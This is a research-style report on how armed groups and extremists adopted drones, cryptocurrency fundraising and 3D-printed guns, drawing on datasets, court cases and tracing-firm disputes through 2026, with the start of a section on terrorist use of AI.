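Chávez and Swed's 2020 dataset includes 40 armed groups that had used drones for any purpose, on every continent except Antarctica. Their separate study, *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, compiled the characteristics of 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019. Links to other groups were the strongest predictor of adopting a drone programme. Iranian sponsorship, a high level of violence and involvement in the drug trade were also predictors.

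Dividing 40 by 998 gives about 4%, which is only a rough guide to how common drones were among armed groups. The two figures come from different datasets, the 40 include groups that used drones only for filming or scouting, and some of the 998 must have disbanded before suitable drones were on sale. The 4% also doesn't measure how often interest in drones led to use, because nobody knows how many of the other groups wanted one.

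Links to other groups matter for drone use, as Horowitz found for suicide bombing and other research found for the pursuit of CBRN weapons by terrorist organisations. The three technologies have little in common, so the pattern probably reflects something about how armed groups learn, though well-connected groups may also be more capable in ways that these studies don't measure.

### The Sahel and Nigeria since 2023

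The fastest recent growth has been in West Africa. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out the first strike in September 2023. A coalition of Tuareg rebels, which later became the Azawad Liberation Front, followed in July 2024. The Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates mainly in Nigeria, made its first documented armed strike in December 2024. According to Lyammouri and Milnes, the time one group takes to match another's new capability has fallen to as little as two months.

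The fourth group, the Islamic State's Sahel Province, may have joined them in January 2026, when it attacked the airport and air base in Niamey, the capital of Niger. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*, notes that some reports describe drones delivering explosives and others only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. If the attackers used drones only for surveillance, this would still be operational use, but the group would come off the list of those with armed drones.

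Counts of the attacks vary. ACLED, a conflict monitor, recorded fewer than ten JNIM drone strikes in 2024 and around 80 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Côte d'Ivoire wary of jihadist threat in north 10 years on* (2026). Yet ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, reports nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025 by insurgent groups across the whole continent, almost three times the 2024 figure. Both counts rose steeply, but even on the higher one, JNIM averaged fewer than seven strikes a month in 2025, about a tenth of the Islamic State's pace in 2017.

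Armed drone use developed more slowly in Nigeria. Chávez and Swed reported in 2020 that Boko Haram, the jihadist group from which ISWAP had split, was using drones for surveillance and that officials feared it would soon arm them. ISWAP's first armed drone strike came more than four years later. By March 2026, ACLED had recorded 16 drone incidents involving ISWAP, ten of them attacks, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026).

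Lyammouri and Milnes argue that a group has usually begun work on its next capability before it first uses the current one in public, so defenders who plan from past strikes are about 18 months behind. This is plausible in general, and the Mosul forms are a good example. But JNIM, the most active group in the region, has shown nothing new for over a year, and its attacks increasingly rely on a simple method it already had. A group can also keep using a method that works instead of adopting a new one.

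### Why adoption was faster than for other weapons

A group that buys a drone doesn't have to make the difficult part itself, which is the stage at which Aum's biologists and al-Qaeda's anthrax project failed. Libyan rebels needed barely a day of training on a commercial drone in 2011, according to someone with a stake in its manufacturer. The pilot also usually survives the loss of a drone and can try again.

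Holding territory gave groups room to practise. All four groups with drone programmes in 2016 controlled some land, and the Islamic State used captured factories and equipment to produce weapons in quantity. The risk analysis company RANE argued in *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) that the Islamic State might be unable to repeat elsewhere what it could do in its own region, since it had long struggled to mount attacks abroad.

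Groups also copied one another and sent trainers. Dass traces the drone methods of the Kurdistan Workers' Party and of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the successor to Jabhat Fateh al-Sham, to the Islamic State's example. allAfrica's *West Africa* names regular armies in Libya and the Middle East as another likely inspiration for groups in the Sahel. In late 2024 the Islamic State's central leadership sent 13 trainers to the Lake Chad basin to teach ISWAP's fighters to operate drones. ISWAP's first documented armed drone strike took place on 24 December 2024. The timing suggests that the training led to the strike, though ISWAP may already have been close to carrying one out. ISWAP's specialists later went to help the Islamic State's Sahel branch.

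States supplied some of the most capable groups. Iran has given the Houthis designs, technical help and training, and the Houthis have used long-range drones that are not sold commercially. According to reports from late 2024, Ukrainian intelligence provided Hayat Tahrir al-Sham with about 150 drones and 20 operators. State support did not make adoption quick for Hezbollah, which had Iranian help but took three times as long as the Islamic State to start using armed drones, mainly because it began before good commercial drones existed.

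Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch shows that the availability of drones was not enough for a group to start using them as weapons. It began dropping munitions from drones only in mid-2023, years after the Islamic State had shown that it could be done. Dass attributes the change to Khaled Batarfi, then the group's leader, who wanted to improve its image while it was in decline and got the drones with Houthi help despite the two movements' ideological differences.

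The record partly supports both the adoption curve and the tacit-knowledge account. The Sahel Province began at a more advanced level than ISWAP, as the curve predicts for a group that starts with better products, but it probably also had ISWAP's specialists. The Tuareg rebels advanced faster than JNIM, although both could buy from the same market, which suggests that organisation and skill still matter. The share of attacks that Lyammouri and Milnes attribute to basic operators fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, so practice evidently improves results even when the drones are easy to fly.

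### Lone attackers in Western countries

Few of these advantages help someone acting alone in Europe or North America. Rassler's 2016 study found no drone plots inspired by the Islamic State outside Iraq and Syria, despite the group's calls for supporters to act at home. In *When Drones Attack* (2018), the intelligence company Stratfor predicted that the difficulty of getting munitions would limit such attacks, and that one in the West would probably cause more panic than damage.

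Another reason was the usual preference for guns and ordinary bombs, which Rassler thought especially relevant to groups whose members are willing to die. Police also had good opportunities to intervene, as the Ferdaus case shows. Commercial drones have improved greatly since Ferdaus's arrest, so if attackers in the West still rarely use them, aircraft quality is unlikely to be the reason. Armed drones did appear outside a war in 2018, when military defectors used them to try to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

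Haugstvedt's data limit how many attacks could have taken place in Western countries up to 2023. About 98 of the 1,122 attacks took place outside the Middle East and North Africa. Myanmar had 27 of these and Mexico 22, which leaves about 49 for the rest of the world over 18 years, including Africa south of the Sahara. Lone attackers in Western countries can account for only some of those 49, and Haugstvedt mentions none in the discussion.

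It is less certain whether such attacks were still rare in late 2026, because Haugstvedt's worldwide count ends in 2023 and the figures that run into 2026 cover only West Africa and the Lake Chad basin. Veilleux-Lepage and Rassler argued in 2025 that the war in Ukraine would set off a new burst of terrorist drone use, because it has made drones cheaper, faster and easier to operate in large numbers. Armed groups in the Sahel had already begun to use methods from that war. For Western countries, the argument is a forecast, and the American plots they describe all date from before 2014.

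## Financial records of cryptocurrency use

Outsiders can rarely see how money reaches an armed group, but some cryptocurrencies leave a public record. Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, lists the amount of every transfer and the addresses that sent and received it. When a group posts an address and asks for donations, anyone can add up what arrived there. Researchers have no comparable record for drones or chemical weapons.

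The ledger shows addresses but no names, so the accuracy of a total depends on how investigators label the addresses. The total will be too low if the group has addresses that nobody has identified, and much too high if investigators include everything that passed through a broker who also had hundreds of other customers. The ledger also doesn't show what happens before money becomes cryptocurrency or after it turns back into cash. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) describes Mohammed Azharuddin Chhipa, a Virginia man who raised money for Islamic State members in Syria and sometimes travelled hundreds of miles to collect it by hand. He sent over $185,000 in cryptocurrency to Türkiye, which was the only part of the money's journey that the ledger recorded, and smugglers then took the money to Syria.

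### Early doubts

*Terrorist Use of Cryptocurrencies*, a 2019 RAND report by Dion-Schwarz, Manheim and Johnston, found "little current evidence" that terrorist organisations had adopted cryptocurrency, although some news reports in the 2010s had suggested that terrorists had unlimited, untraceable digital money. The report drew on a literature review and interviews with current and former intelligence and law enforcement officials, and compared what terrorist groups need from money with what existing cryptocurrencies offered. It considered fundraising the most suitable use, and noted signs that some groups were raising funds this way. Fundraising depends most on ease of use for donors. Paying for an attack requires anonymity, security and reliability, and the report considered the security of existing cryptocurrencies probably inadequate. Large sums were also hard to spend anonymously.

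Fanusie (2018) testified to the US Congress that jihadist groups usually have to buy things with cash, often in places with unreliable technology, and that cash is more anonymous than bitcoin. Quartz reported that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had found that terrorist groups mostly used cryptocurrency for small payments such as web hosting. Europol also found websites affiliated with the Islamic State that had asked for donations in late 2017, when the price of bitcoin was near its peak.

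By 2019, a few groups had moved from interest to use. The specialists agreed that the sums were small but were less sure that they would stay small. Fanusie and the RAND team expected some of the barriers to fall as the technology improved.

### Hamas's appeals for bitcoin

By 2019, the al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, were asking supporters for bitcoin on Telegram. An address in one of their posts received about $30,000 that year, according to the German broadcaster DW. DW also cites a US State Department estimate that Iran gives Hamas and other Palestinian groups around $100 million a year. The $30,000 is about 0.03% of that amount, although the Brigades may have had other addresses.

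In August 2020 American prosecutors announced that they had dismantled online fundraising campaigns by the al-Qassam Brigades, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Global Disruption of Three Terror Finance Cyber-Enabled Campaigns* calls the operation the largest ever seizure of terrorist organisations' cryptocurrency accounts. The Counter Extremism Project's *U.S. Seizes Cryptocurrency Assets Of Terror Groups* (2020) puts the seizure at nearly $2 million and 300 accounts. That figure excludes any money that investigators did not find or that the groups had already spent, so it is a minimum for what they had received, though a modest one for three of the world's best-known armed groups.

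The Brigades kept asking for bitcoin for more than two years after the seizures, and MEMRI, which monitors jihadist media, found an appeal as late as 10 April 2023. Later that month the Brigades announced that they would stop accepting it, blaming an increase in "hostile" activity against donors, according to Reuters' *Hamas armed wing announces suspension of bitcoin fundraising* (2023). Bitcoin's public ledger had made this activity easier. Investigators can group related transactions and then make the companies that handled them reveal who was involved (Fortune, 2023).

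After years of using bitcoin, the al-Qassam Brigades announced that they were giving it up, saying that their opponents' countermeasures were the reason. Armed groups rarely make such announcements. The group had reached routine use and then retreated, much as the last phase of the adoption curve would predict. But the announcement covered only bitcoin and may have been meant partly to reassure donors. Cryptocurrency fundraising for Hamas also continued. Elliptic, a blockchain-tracing company, estimated that Hamas raised about $21,000 in cryptocurrency in the weeks after it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

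### The dispute of October 2023

Three days after the attack, the Wall Street Journal reported that Palestinian armed groups had received far larger sums. According to Fortune's account of the story, addresses that Israeli officials linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group that coordinates with Hamas, received as much as $93 million between August 2021 and June 2023. The figure for Hamas was $41 million since mid-2021. Together that is up to $134 million, or roughly $65 million a year. If it had all belonged to the two groups, cryptocurrency would have brought in about two-thirds as much as Iran provided. Within a week, 105 members of the US Congress wrote to the White House and the Treasury to ask for official estimates and a plan to stop the flow.

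The $93 million came from Elliptic's data, and Elliptic said that the newspaper had misread it. Fortune reported that the company had found no evidence that crypto fundraising came close to that amount. Chainalysis, a rival tracing firm, objected that the total included unrelated transactions handled by service providers that worked like hawala brokers. In hawala, an informal transfer system, a customer pays a broker in one place, the broker's partner pays out in another, and the two brokers settle later. Most of these brokers' customers have nothing to do with any armed group.

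A seizure list records which addresses an armed group used, but not how much of the money in them was the group's. Suppose a money-changer with 500 customers takes in $50 million of cryptocurrency over two years, including $400,000 from a financier for an armed group. The authorities have good reason to put the money-changer's addresses on a seizure list, because the group used them. But a researcher who counts everything those addresses received will credit the group with $50 million, 125 times the true figure. The total rises further if the money-changer moves funds between his own addresses, because each transfer counts as a new receipt.

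Chainalysis found that only $450,000 of the $93 million in Islamic Jihad money, less than 0.5%, had gone to an address with known terrorist links, according to a summary on the crypto news site Coinlive. The $450,000 is probably too low because it leaves out any address that the firm had not identified. The Wall Street Journal later corrected its article to say that Islamic Jihad and Hezbollah may have exchanged up to $12 million, about 13% of the original figure. The $12 million refers to transfers between two armed groups, so it doesn't measure donations.

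The newspaper's mistake was understandable. According to CoinDesk's *Media Reported Hamas Got Millions Via Crypto* (2023), one of the newspaper's reporters answered Elliptic by pointing to the company's own post from that July, which described Israeli seizures of "crypto wallets worth $94 million linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad". Most readers would take that to mean the group had $94 million.

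The critics also had their own interests. Tracing firms have cryptocurrency companies as customers, and Sheila Warren (2023), who demanded a correction from the newspaper, led an industry lobby group. Their objection to the method is still correct, since it doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. But they did not establish how much the armed groups received. The evidence in this dispute is consistent with Islamic Jihad having received anything from under $1 million to several million dollars, and it gives little support to the figure of $93 million.

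### Stablecoins and the Islamic State's affiliates

While Hamas's armed wing was retreating from bitcoin, the Islamic State was using cryptocurrency more. According to the Treasury's 2026 assessment, the group expanded its use in 2024 and 2025, both for donations from abroad and for transfers within the organisation. The most active user appears to be its Afghanistan-based branch, ISIS-K. The branch prints codes for cryptocurrency donations in its magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, and has reportedly raised tens of thousands of dollars that way. It also reportedly sent at least $2,000 to the men who attacked the Crocus concert hall in Moscow in 2024. The sum was small, but it went to people who carried out a major attack, so the size of a transfer can be a poor guide to its importance.

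*Overseas Contingency Operations* (Sullivan, 2026), an unaudited summary from the Treasury's inspector general, reports that ISIS-K "relies heavily on virtual assets" to receive money from the Islamic State's leaders and from international donors. The Islamic State also moves some of its reserves out of Iraq and Syria as cryptocurrency, and uses it to send money to people in Syrian displacement camps.

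Some of this money is now in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and keeps at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Their price is steadier than bitcoin's, but the issuer can freeze them, which nobody can do with bitcoin. On 1 July 2026 the US government added 134 cryptocurrency addresses to its sanctions listing for ISIS-K. Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, then froze more than 100 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Tether Freezes Over 100 Crypto Wallets After US Treasury Targets ISIS-K* (2026). Some of these accounts may have belonged to a drug cartel's network that the Treasury had also targeted.

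The 134 addresses had moved over $2 million, according to TRM Labs' *OFAC Sanctions 134 ISKP Cryptocurrency Addresses Tied to USD 2 Million*. TRM Labs is also a tracing firm, and its figure warrants the same caution as Elliptic's. Money that passed through several of the addresses may have been counted more than once, and some of the addresses may belong to intermediaries. Even if all $2 million belonged to ISIS-K, the average would be only about $15,000 an address.

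The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) contains the 37th report of the team that monitors sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The report describes how ISIS-K lost control of around $100,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency that conceals transaction details. Police had arrested several of its members, and nobody else could open their digital wallets.

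The other case is the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Satellite internet now lets its members turn cryptocurrency into mobile-phone money in the bush, far from phone masts. Fanusie named poor infrastructure as one of the barriers in 2018, and satellite internet has removed it for this group at least.

### Beside cash and informal transfer

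The US Treasury's terrorist financing risk assessment states that digital assets "are not the primary method" by which terrorist groups move funds abroad, although they have become popular with supporters in the United States. The Islamic State still relies heavily on cash and money transmitters. The assessment lists money services businesses, particularly hawala, among the main weaknesses, according to Global Sanctions' *US Treasury publishes risk assessments on Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing* (2026).

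The Treasury's sanctions show a similar mixture. *Treasury Targets ISIS Facilitators and Disrupts Terrorist Financial Networks* (June 2026) names six businesses that moved money for the Islamic State or its West African branch. One, the Syrian firm Bitcoin Xchange, had handled transfers from at least five countries. The others were a Turkish company that began as a hawala, a second Turkish company that worked for the first, and three Nigerian bureaux de change.

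The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, drew on a wider range of countries for its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025), which used contributions from more than 80 jurisdictions and over 840 submissions from companies, academics and think tanks. It lists virtual assets alongside cash, hawala, banks, crowdfunding and shell companies as methods of terrorist financing. The Cayman Islands' financial regulator, CIMA, emphasises in its summary, *New FATF Insights on Terrorist Financing*, that groups combine old methods with new ones. This makes it harder to estimate cryptocurrency's share of terrorist financing, because the same donation may move as cash, then as a stablecoin, then through a hawala broker.

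No one can give a reliable percentage, because no one has a total for cash. The sums below measure different things, but they give an idea of scale.

| Money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin sent to an al-Qassam address | About $30,000 | Receipts in 2019 |
| Cryptocurrency at 134 ISIS-K addresses | Over $2 million | All movements up to July 2026, possibly with double counting |
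| Extortion by the Islamic State's African branches | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Income each month |
| The Islamic State's central reserves | About $10 million, down from $500 million at its height | Money held in late 2024 |
| One ransom reportedly paid to JNIM | About $50 million | A single kidnapping in 2025 |
| Iranian support for Palestinian groups | About $100 million | Income each year |

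The ransom alone was about 25 times everything that moved through the ISIS-K addresses. JNIM reportedly received it for a member of a Gulf royal family, and the UN team notes that the group's other ransoms were mostly smaller and paid in cash. Groups that hold territory can also tax the people who live there, and bitcoin donations are no substitute for that revenue. According to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the UN team's next report, covering the period to June 2026, again found that financing relied heavily on local extortion and taxation, but described a growing role for both cryptocurrency and hawala.

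Cryptocurrency's share is probably highest for groups or branches that depend on distant supporters, such as ISIS-K, and for individual donors in rich countries. But money sent this way might have arrived without it. Fortune argued in October 2023 that most or all of the $41 million attributed to Hamas would have reached it anyway, as gold, banknotes or transfers through shady bank accounts. That is a guess, but it is reasonable for a group with a state sponsor and less convincing for a supporter in Virginia sending a few thousand dollars to a Syrian camp.

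Armed groups' interest in cryptocurrency became operational use early and with little difficulty, unlike their interest in biological weapons. Nobody has counted the groups that considered cryptocurrency and decided against it, so the share of interested groups that went on to use it is unknown, but it is almost certainly high. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues were right to doubt that every obstacle would be gone by 2025. The remaining obstacles did not stop several groups from using cryptocurrency routinely, but these groups did not depend on it. Most of their money still came from people they could tax, rob or kidnap, or from a friendly state.

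## Court cases involving 3D-printed guns

A 3D printer builds objects layer by layer from a digital file, usually in plastic, and anyone can buy one. In May 2013, an American group published files for the first almost entirely 3D-printed gun. Within a week, two British journalists had printed the gun and carried its parts onto a Eurostar train, and commentators were warning of hijackings and assassinations. *Printing Terror* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) found that over the following decade extremists became more interested in printed guns, but the feared hijackings and assassinations did not happen. In December 2024, a gunman in New York killed a health insurance executive with a pistol that prosecutors say was partly printed.

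Printed guns leave no public ledger, so most of what researchers know about them comes from arrests and trials.

### From files to gunfire

Headlines about 3D-printed guns often blur four stages that need to be kept separate. Possessing the files shows interest, although some countries treat it as a crime. Printing parts is an attempt to acquire a weapon, holding a working gun is possession, and firing it in an attack is operational use. *CTRL, HATE, PRINT* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2021) reports that when British police raided the home of Dean Morrice, a neo-Nazi and former army driver, in 2020, they found a printed weapon that did not work. A court jailed Morrice for 18 years for ten terrorism-related offences.

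*The Future is Now* (Basra, 2022) lists nine cases involving 3D-printed guns in Europe and Australia between October 2019 and April 2022. Four were in the United Kingdom, and Germany, Spain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia had one each. Eight involved the far right, and the ninth involved a dissident republican paramilitary group in Northern Ireland.

Only one of the nine cases, in the German city of Halle, ended in an attack. In two others the suspects seem to have had complete guns. One was a Dutchman who had also bought ammunition. The other was the Northern Irish group, which displayed its guns at an Easter commemoration in Belfast but did not show whether they could fire. In five cases the suspects had got as far as making guns or parts when the police arrived. In the last case, a 17-year-old in Essex tried to buy a gun from an undercover officer.

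Veilleux-Lepage's 2024 dataset is larger but covers only right-wing extremists. It has 35 cases in 18 countries between January 2017 and 1 June 2024. Two date from before 2020. There were four in 2020, eight in each of the next two years, 11 in 2023 and two in the first five months of 2024. In 12 cases the suspects had only files, and in the other 23 they had tried to make or obtain a gun. (The article also gives this figure as 22, but only 23 makes the total add up.)

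| Furthest stage | Basra, 9 cases | Veilleux-Lepage, 35 right-wing cases |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 0 | 12 |
| Trying to buy a gun, or making one | 6 | 22, including any who finished it |
| Holding a complete gun | 2 | Not counted separately |
| Killing someone in an attack | 1 | 1 |

The Halle attack is the only one of the 35 cases in which Veilleux-Lepage describes a killing. That is 3% of all the cases, or 4% of those in which people went beyond files. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 15%, but even that is far below the 48% of recorded CBRN events that became attacks.

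The two figures differ partly because START learned of many CBRN events from attacks, whereas nearly all the printed-gun cases began with an arrest, which may have stopped a plan that would have gone further. As with CBRN plots, counting unrecorded interest would lower the rate. Missed attacks could raise it, but a fatal shooting by an extremist rarely goes unnoticed, even if nobody realises the gun was printed.

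### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025) counts at least 36 far-right cases, 24 of which involved people acting alone. Someone made or tried to make a gun in 41% of the cases, compared with 66% in Veilleux-Lepage's data, which also includes attempts to obtain one. The two datasets are almost the same size, so much of the gap probably comes from what each researcher chose to include.

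*Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (Dass, 2025) draws on a broader database of 325 cases worldwide between 2013 and August 2025, most of them criminal. Dass looked closely at 80 cases since 2018 that involved people aged 24 or under. About two-thirds concerned making or possessing guns. Someone fired a gun in eight of the 80 (10%), but most of those shootings were accidental or unplanned. Nineteen cases were linked to terrorism, 17 of them to the far right.

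Jihadists came to printed guns late, and Basra knew of none in Europe who had tried to make or acquire one by 2022. He suggested that their propaganda favoured stabbings, vehicle attacks and explosives, and that designs circulated much less in their online spaces than in far-right ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Interest in 3D-Printed Firearms Rising Among Islamist Militants* later found more discussion but little adoption. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reported two jihadist cases from the autumn of 2025, including arrests in Belgium, and judged that printed guns were still an experimental or supplementary capability for jihadists. It also cited a United Nations report from July 2024 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, was experimenting with printing weapons and drone parts. A few jihadists have therefore tried to make or acquire printed guns, but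 none is known to have carried out an attack with one.

### The Halle attack

On Yom Kippur, 9 October 2019, a 27-year-old white nationalist named Stephan Balliet tried to break into a synagogue in Halle and kill the worshippers while streaming the attack online. He owned six guns, five of them home-made. One of the three aims in his manifesto was to prove that improvised weapons were viable.

Balliet could not get past a locked door. His explosives were ineffective and his guns repeatedly malfunctioned. He shot dead a passer-by and then killed a second person at a Turkish restaurant. Prothom Alo's *Europe's police keep wary eye on threat from 3D-printed guns* reports that he said in his own video, "At least I've demonstrated how useless improvised weapons are."

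The Halle attack is weaker evidence about 3D printing than its reputation suggests. Basra notes that Balliet's main gun had only a small, cosmetic printed part, although others in his arsenal had more. The attack was mostly a test of workshop-made guns, which armed groups have used for generations. The Provisional IRA made crude ones, as did Chechen fighters, who hoped to use them to capture better weapons.

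Balliet also owned a conventional gun and knew that his home-made ones might fail, so Veilleux-Lepage treats his choice to use them as largely symbolic. A plotter who cared only about killing would probably have chosen differently, which makes the Halle attack weak evidence of what such a person would do with a printer.

The far right regarded the attack as a failure, but Balliet's manifesto and video later turned up on the computers of other plotters, including Morrice. Basra could not say whether these plotters took the attack as inspiration or as a lesson in what to avoid. He contrasts Halle with the truck attack in Nice in 2016 and the live-streamed mosque shootings in Christchurch in 2019, both of which others copied. In his view, printed guns had not had a breakthrough of that kind by 2022.

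### The killing of Brian Thompson

Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, died outside a Manhattan hotel on 4 December 2024. Police arrested Luigi Mangione in Pennsylvania five days later. On 14 August 2026, Mangione admitted in federal court that he had shot Thompson and pleaded guilty to two stalking charges (Deese, 2026, *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty in UnitedHealthcare CEO Brian Thompson murder case*).

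According to Miller's *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (2026), at the start of December 2026 a federal judge was due to sentence Mangione on 18 December. The maximum is life, and the advisory guidelines suggest roughly 24 to 30 years. New York State still wanted to try him for murder and weapons offences, but Judge Gregory Carro had cancelled that trial date in August, according to News 12's *Luigi Mangione's state murder trial postponed indefinitely amid double jeopardy fight* (2026).

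The defence argues that New York's double jeopardy law, which gives broader protection than the US Constitution, bars a second prosecution for the same killing. Manhattan prosecutors answered in October that murder "has nothing to do" with the stalking charges (Scannell, del Valle and Brown, 2026, *State prosecutors argue Luigi Mangione's 'different crimes' mean double jeopardy doesn't apply*). Carro was to hold a hearing on 10 December. Miller interviewed a former federal prosecutor who thought the murder charge would probably survive.

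The federal firearms charge was dismissed before the plea, so any remaining weapons charges are in the state case. No jury has yet considered how the pistol was made.

Whether the killing was terrorism depends on the definition. In September 2025 Carro threw out the state's terrorism charges. Common Dreams' *NY State Judge Throws Out Terrorism Charges Against Luigi Mangione* (2025) quotes his reasoning that Mangione had clearly expressed hostility to the company and the industry, but that this did not show he meant to "intimidate and coerce a civilian population". The ruling decides the question only under New York's statute. Researchers often use wider definitions, such as START's rules for its CBRN database. Mangione wrote that the killing "had to be done", and a researcher applying similar rules to guns could reasonably include him.

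Although the killing is famous, including it raises the rate by only two or three percentage points. Adding it to Veilleux-Lepage's 35 cases would raise the share that ended in a fatal attack from 3% to 6% (two of 36). But his dataset covers only the far right, and a count that includes other motives should also include their failed cases. These include the Belfast paramilitaries, an Italian anarchist arrested in March 2024, the two jihadist cases from 2025 and three cases he left out because the ideology was unclear. With those, the rate is two in 43, or 5%, and any other case since June 2024 would lower it further unless it ended in a killing.

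The shooting was also very different from what people feared in 2013, which was that someone would smuggle a plastic gun on to an aircraft or into a guarded building. The killer shot Thompson on a city street, in a country where most adults can legally buy a pistol.

### Where ordinary guns are hard to get

Printing a gun makes most sense for someone who cannot easily buy one. The United Kingdom, which has banned nearly all handguns, accounts for nine of Veilleux-Lepage's 35 cases, more than any other country. The count may be high partly because British prosecutors readily use terrorism law against people who only possess files, but the figures don't support this as the main explanation. Three of the nine British cases concerned files alone. If such cases are excluded for every country, the United Kingdom still has six of the remaining 23, the same 26% share as before.

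The contrast is sharper in Dass's data on 80 cases involving young people. Four of the 43 cases in the United States (9%) involve the far right, compared with eight of the 13 in the United Kingdom (62%). British police and journalists may pay more attention to printed guns when the owner is an extremist. American extremists also probably have less need to print guns, since they can usually buy them.

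According to Basra, the Buffalo shooter, who attacked a supermarket in New York State in 2022, twice wrote in his diary about 3D-printing a component, then dropped the idea and used guns he could obtain legally. Binder recorded the same return to familiar weapons among CBRN plotters. This probably happens far more often than anyone knows, since few people leave a diary.

Extremists in countries with strict gun laws can still get guns without printing them. *Buy It, Steal It, Print It* (Pauwels and Herbach, 2024) covers 118 cases of European right-wing extremists who had guns or tried to get them between 2019 and April 2024. Of the 95 cases where the source of the guns was known, 76 involved at least one illegal gun and 41 involved at least one legal gun, so at least 22 involved both. Even in Europe, many extremists can get guns legally, most often with a sport-shooting licence.

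Necessity is not the only reason people print guns. Veilleux-Lepage judged that the suspects wanted a printed gun as an alternative to a conventional one in 17 cases, but in six of the 23 attempts they already had conventional guns. One of these suspects was an American soldier who could legally have bought more. For some of them, the printed gun was partly a symbol of their beliefs.

Printing a gun also takes considerable time and effort, according to Basra, and each step can put off less committed people. In Singapore, a 17-year-old who planned to attack mosques discussed a printed gun with an American gun maker but gave up the idea, citing cost and technical problems. Such cases suggest that tacit knowledge still matters, though less than for a biological weapon, since Dass and Veilleux-Lepage both report that newer designs are getting easier to build.

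### Criminals and the rebels in Myanmar

Most people caught with printed guns are not terrorists. The trade website 3DPrint.com counted 342 arrests worldwide from 2013 to mid-2024, including 142 in 2023 (*3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023*). Dass's database held 165 cases in March 2024 (*3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*), about half as many, partly because one case can involve several arrests.

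Criminals want weapons to use or to sell. According to The Conversation's *Gun control is dead, and we killed it*, three men in 2023 became the first people in Britain convicted of trying to supply other criminal groups with printed guns, and they received a combined 37 years in prison. Some extremists also had a financial motive, which Veilleux-Lepage found in five of his 35 cases.

One of those sellers, an American named Timothy Watson, sold more than 600 printed gun accessories. His customer Steven Carrillo killed two officers in California in 2020, but it is unclear from court papers and press reports whether he used Watson's product. Veilleux-Lepage's dataset therefore includes Watson but not Carrillo. If Carrillo did use the product, the dataset is missing a fatal attack, though the printed part would only have modified an ordinary gun.

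Insurgents fighting Myanmar's military government have gone furthest in using 3D-printed guns. GNET describes this as among the first known uses of printed guns on a battlefield, and reports that security forces seized 11 of them, which looked well made, in a single shipment. Veilleux-Lepage writes that the rebels use the guns to ambush soldiers, and that the guns became an essential part of the resistance because they are cheap and easy to make. Myanmar is probably the only place where an armed group has come to use printed guns routinely.

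Unlike a lone plotter in Europe, the rebels were short of conventional weapons, had many people to arm, and fought in a war zone where police raids were not the main obstacle. Counts should therefore separate insurgents from lone plotters, as they should for CBRN attacks.

### Possession and disputed intent

A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that official British crime statistics do not record offences with printed guns separately (Parallel Parliament, *Firearms*, 2026). Police in other countries sometimes mistake printed guns for toys or replicas. Researchers therefore rely on press reports and court papers, and a rise in cases may partly reflect more reporting.

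A conviction does not show that someone planned an attack. In July 2024 police arrested Robert Adamski in London and found a printer at his home partway through making a gun component. Counter Terrorism Policing said it had found no evidence that he planned to use a weapon against anyone. Solicitor News' *Man jailed for 15 years after police find 3D-printed firearms and extremist* (2026) reported that a court jailed him for a total of 15 years. In Australia, a white nationalist who had tried to make a gun received two years of supervision in the community. Sentences vary too much between countries to show how close each person was to violence.

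Courts and researchers also change their minds about motive. Police in Adelaide found a printed gun at the home of Artem Vasilyev in 2021. Basra left him out of the 2022 list because his beliefs were unclear, and Veilleux-Lepage added him after prosecutors argued at his trial in May 2024 that he wanted to advance white nationalism. In Sweden, Jim Holmgren had gun parts and explosive materials on his farm, but prosecutors did not charge him with terrorism because he had no fixed plan or target. The court acquitted him of the most serious charge he faced and convicted him of weapons and explosives offences.

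Police or press reports tied the printed gun to a violent plot in 19 of Veilleux-Lepage's 35 cases. If only those 19 count as cases where someone meant to use one, the rate from intention to fatal attack is about 5%, with Halle as the one fatal attack.

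## Reports of AI use by terrorist groups and plotters

Police can seize a printed gun, but evidence that someone planned an attack with a chatbot is usually a record on a phone or a company's server, or a witness's memory. Researchers took longer to find this evidence than evidence of printed guns.

In June 2025, GNET described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated. ISWAP, the Islamic State's branch around Lake Chad, was reportedly using AI to edit videos and written messages. Specialists mostly took the same view of armed groups elsewhere. Until recently, they thought such groups used AI largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). But they based that view on online forums and Telegram groups, where propaganda is much easier to find than attack planning.

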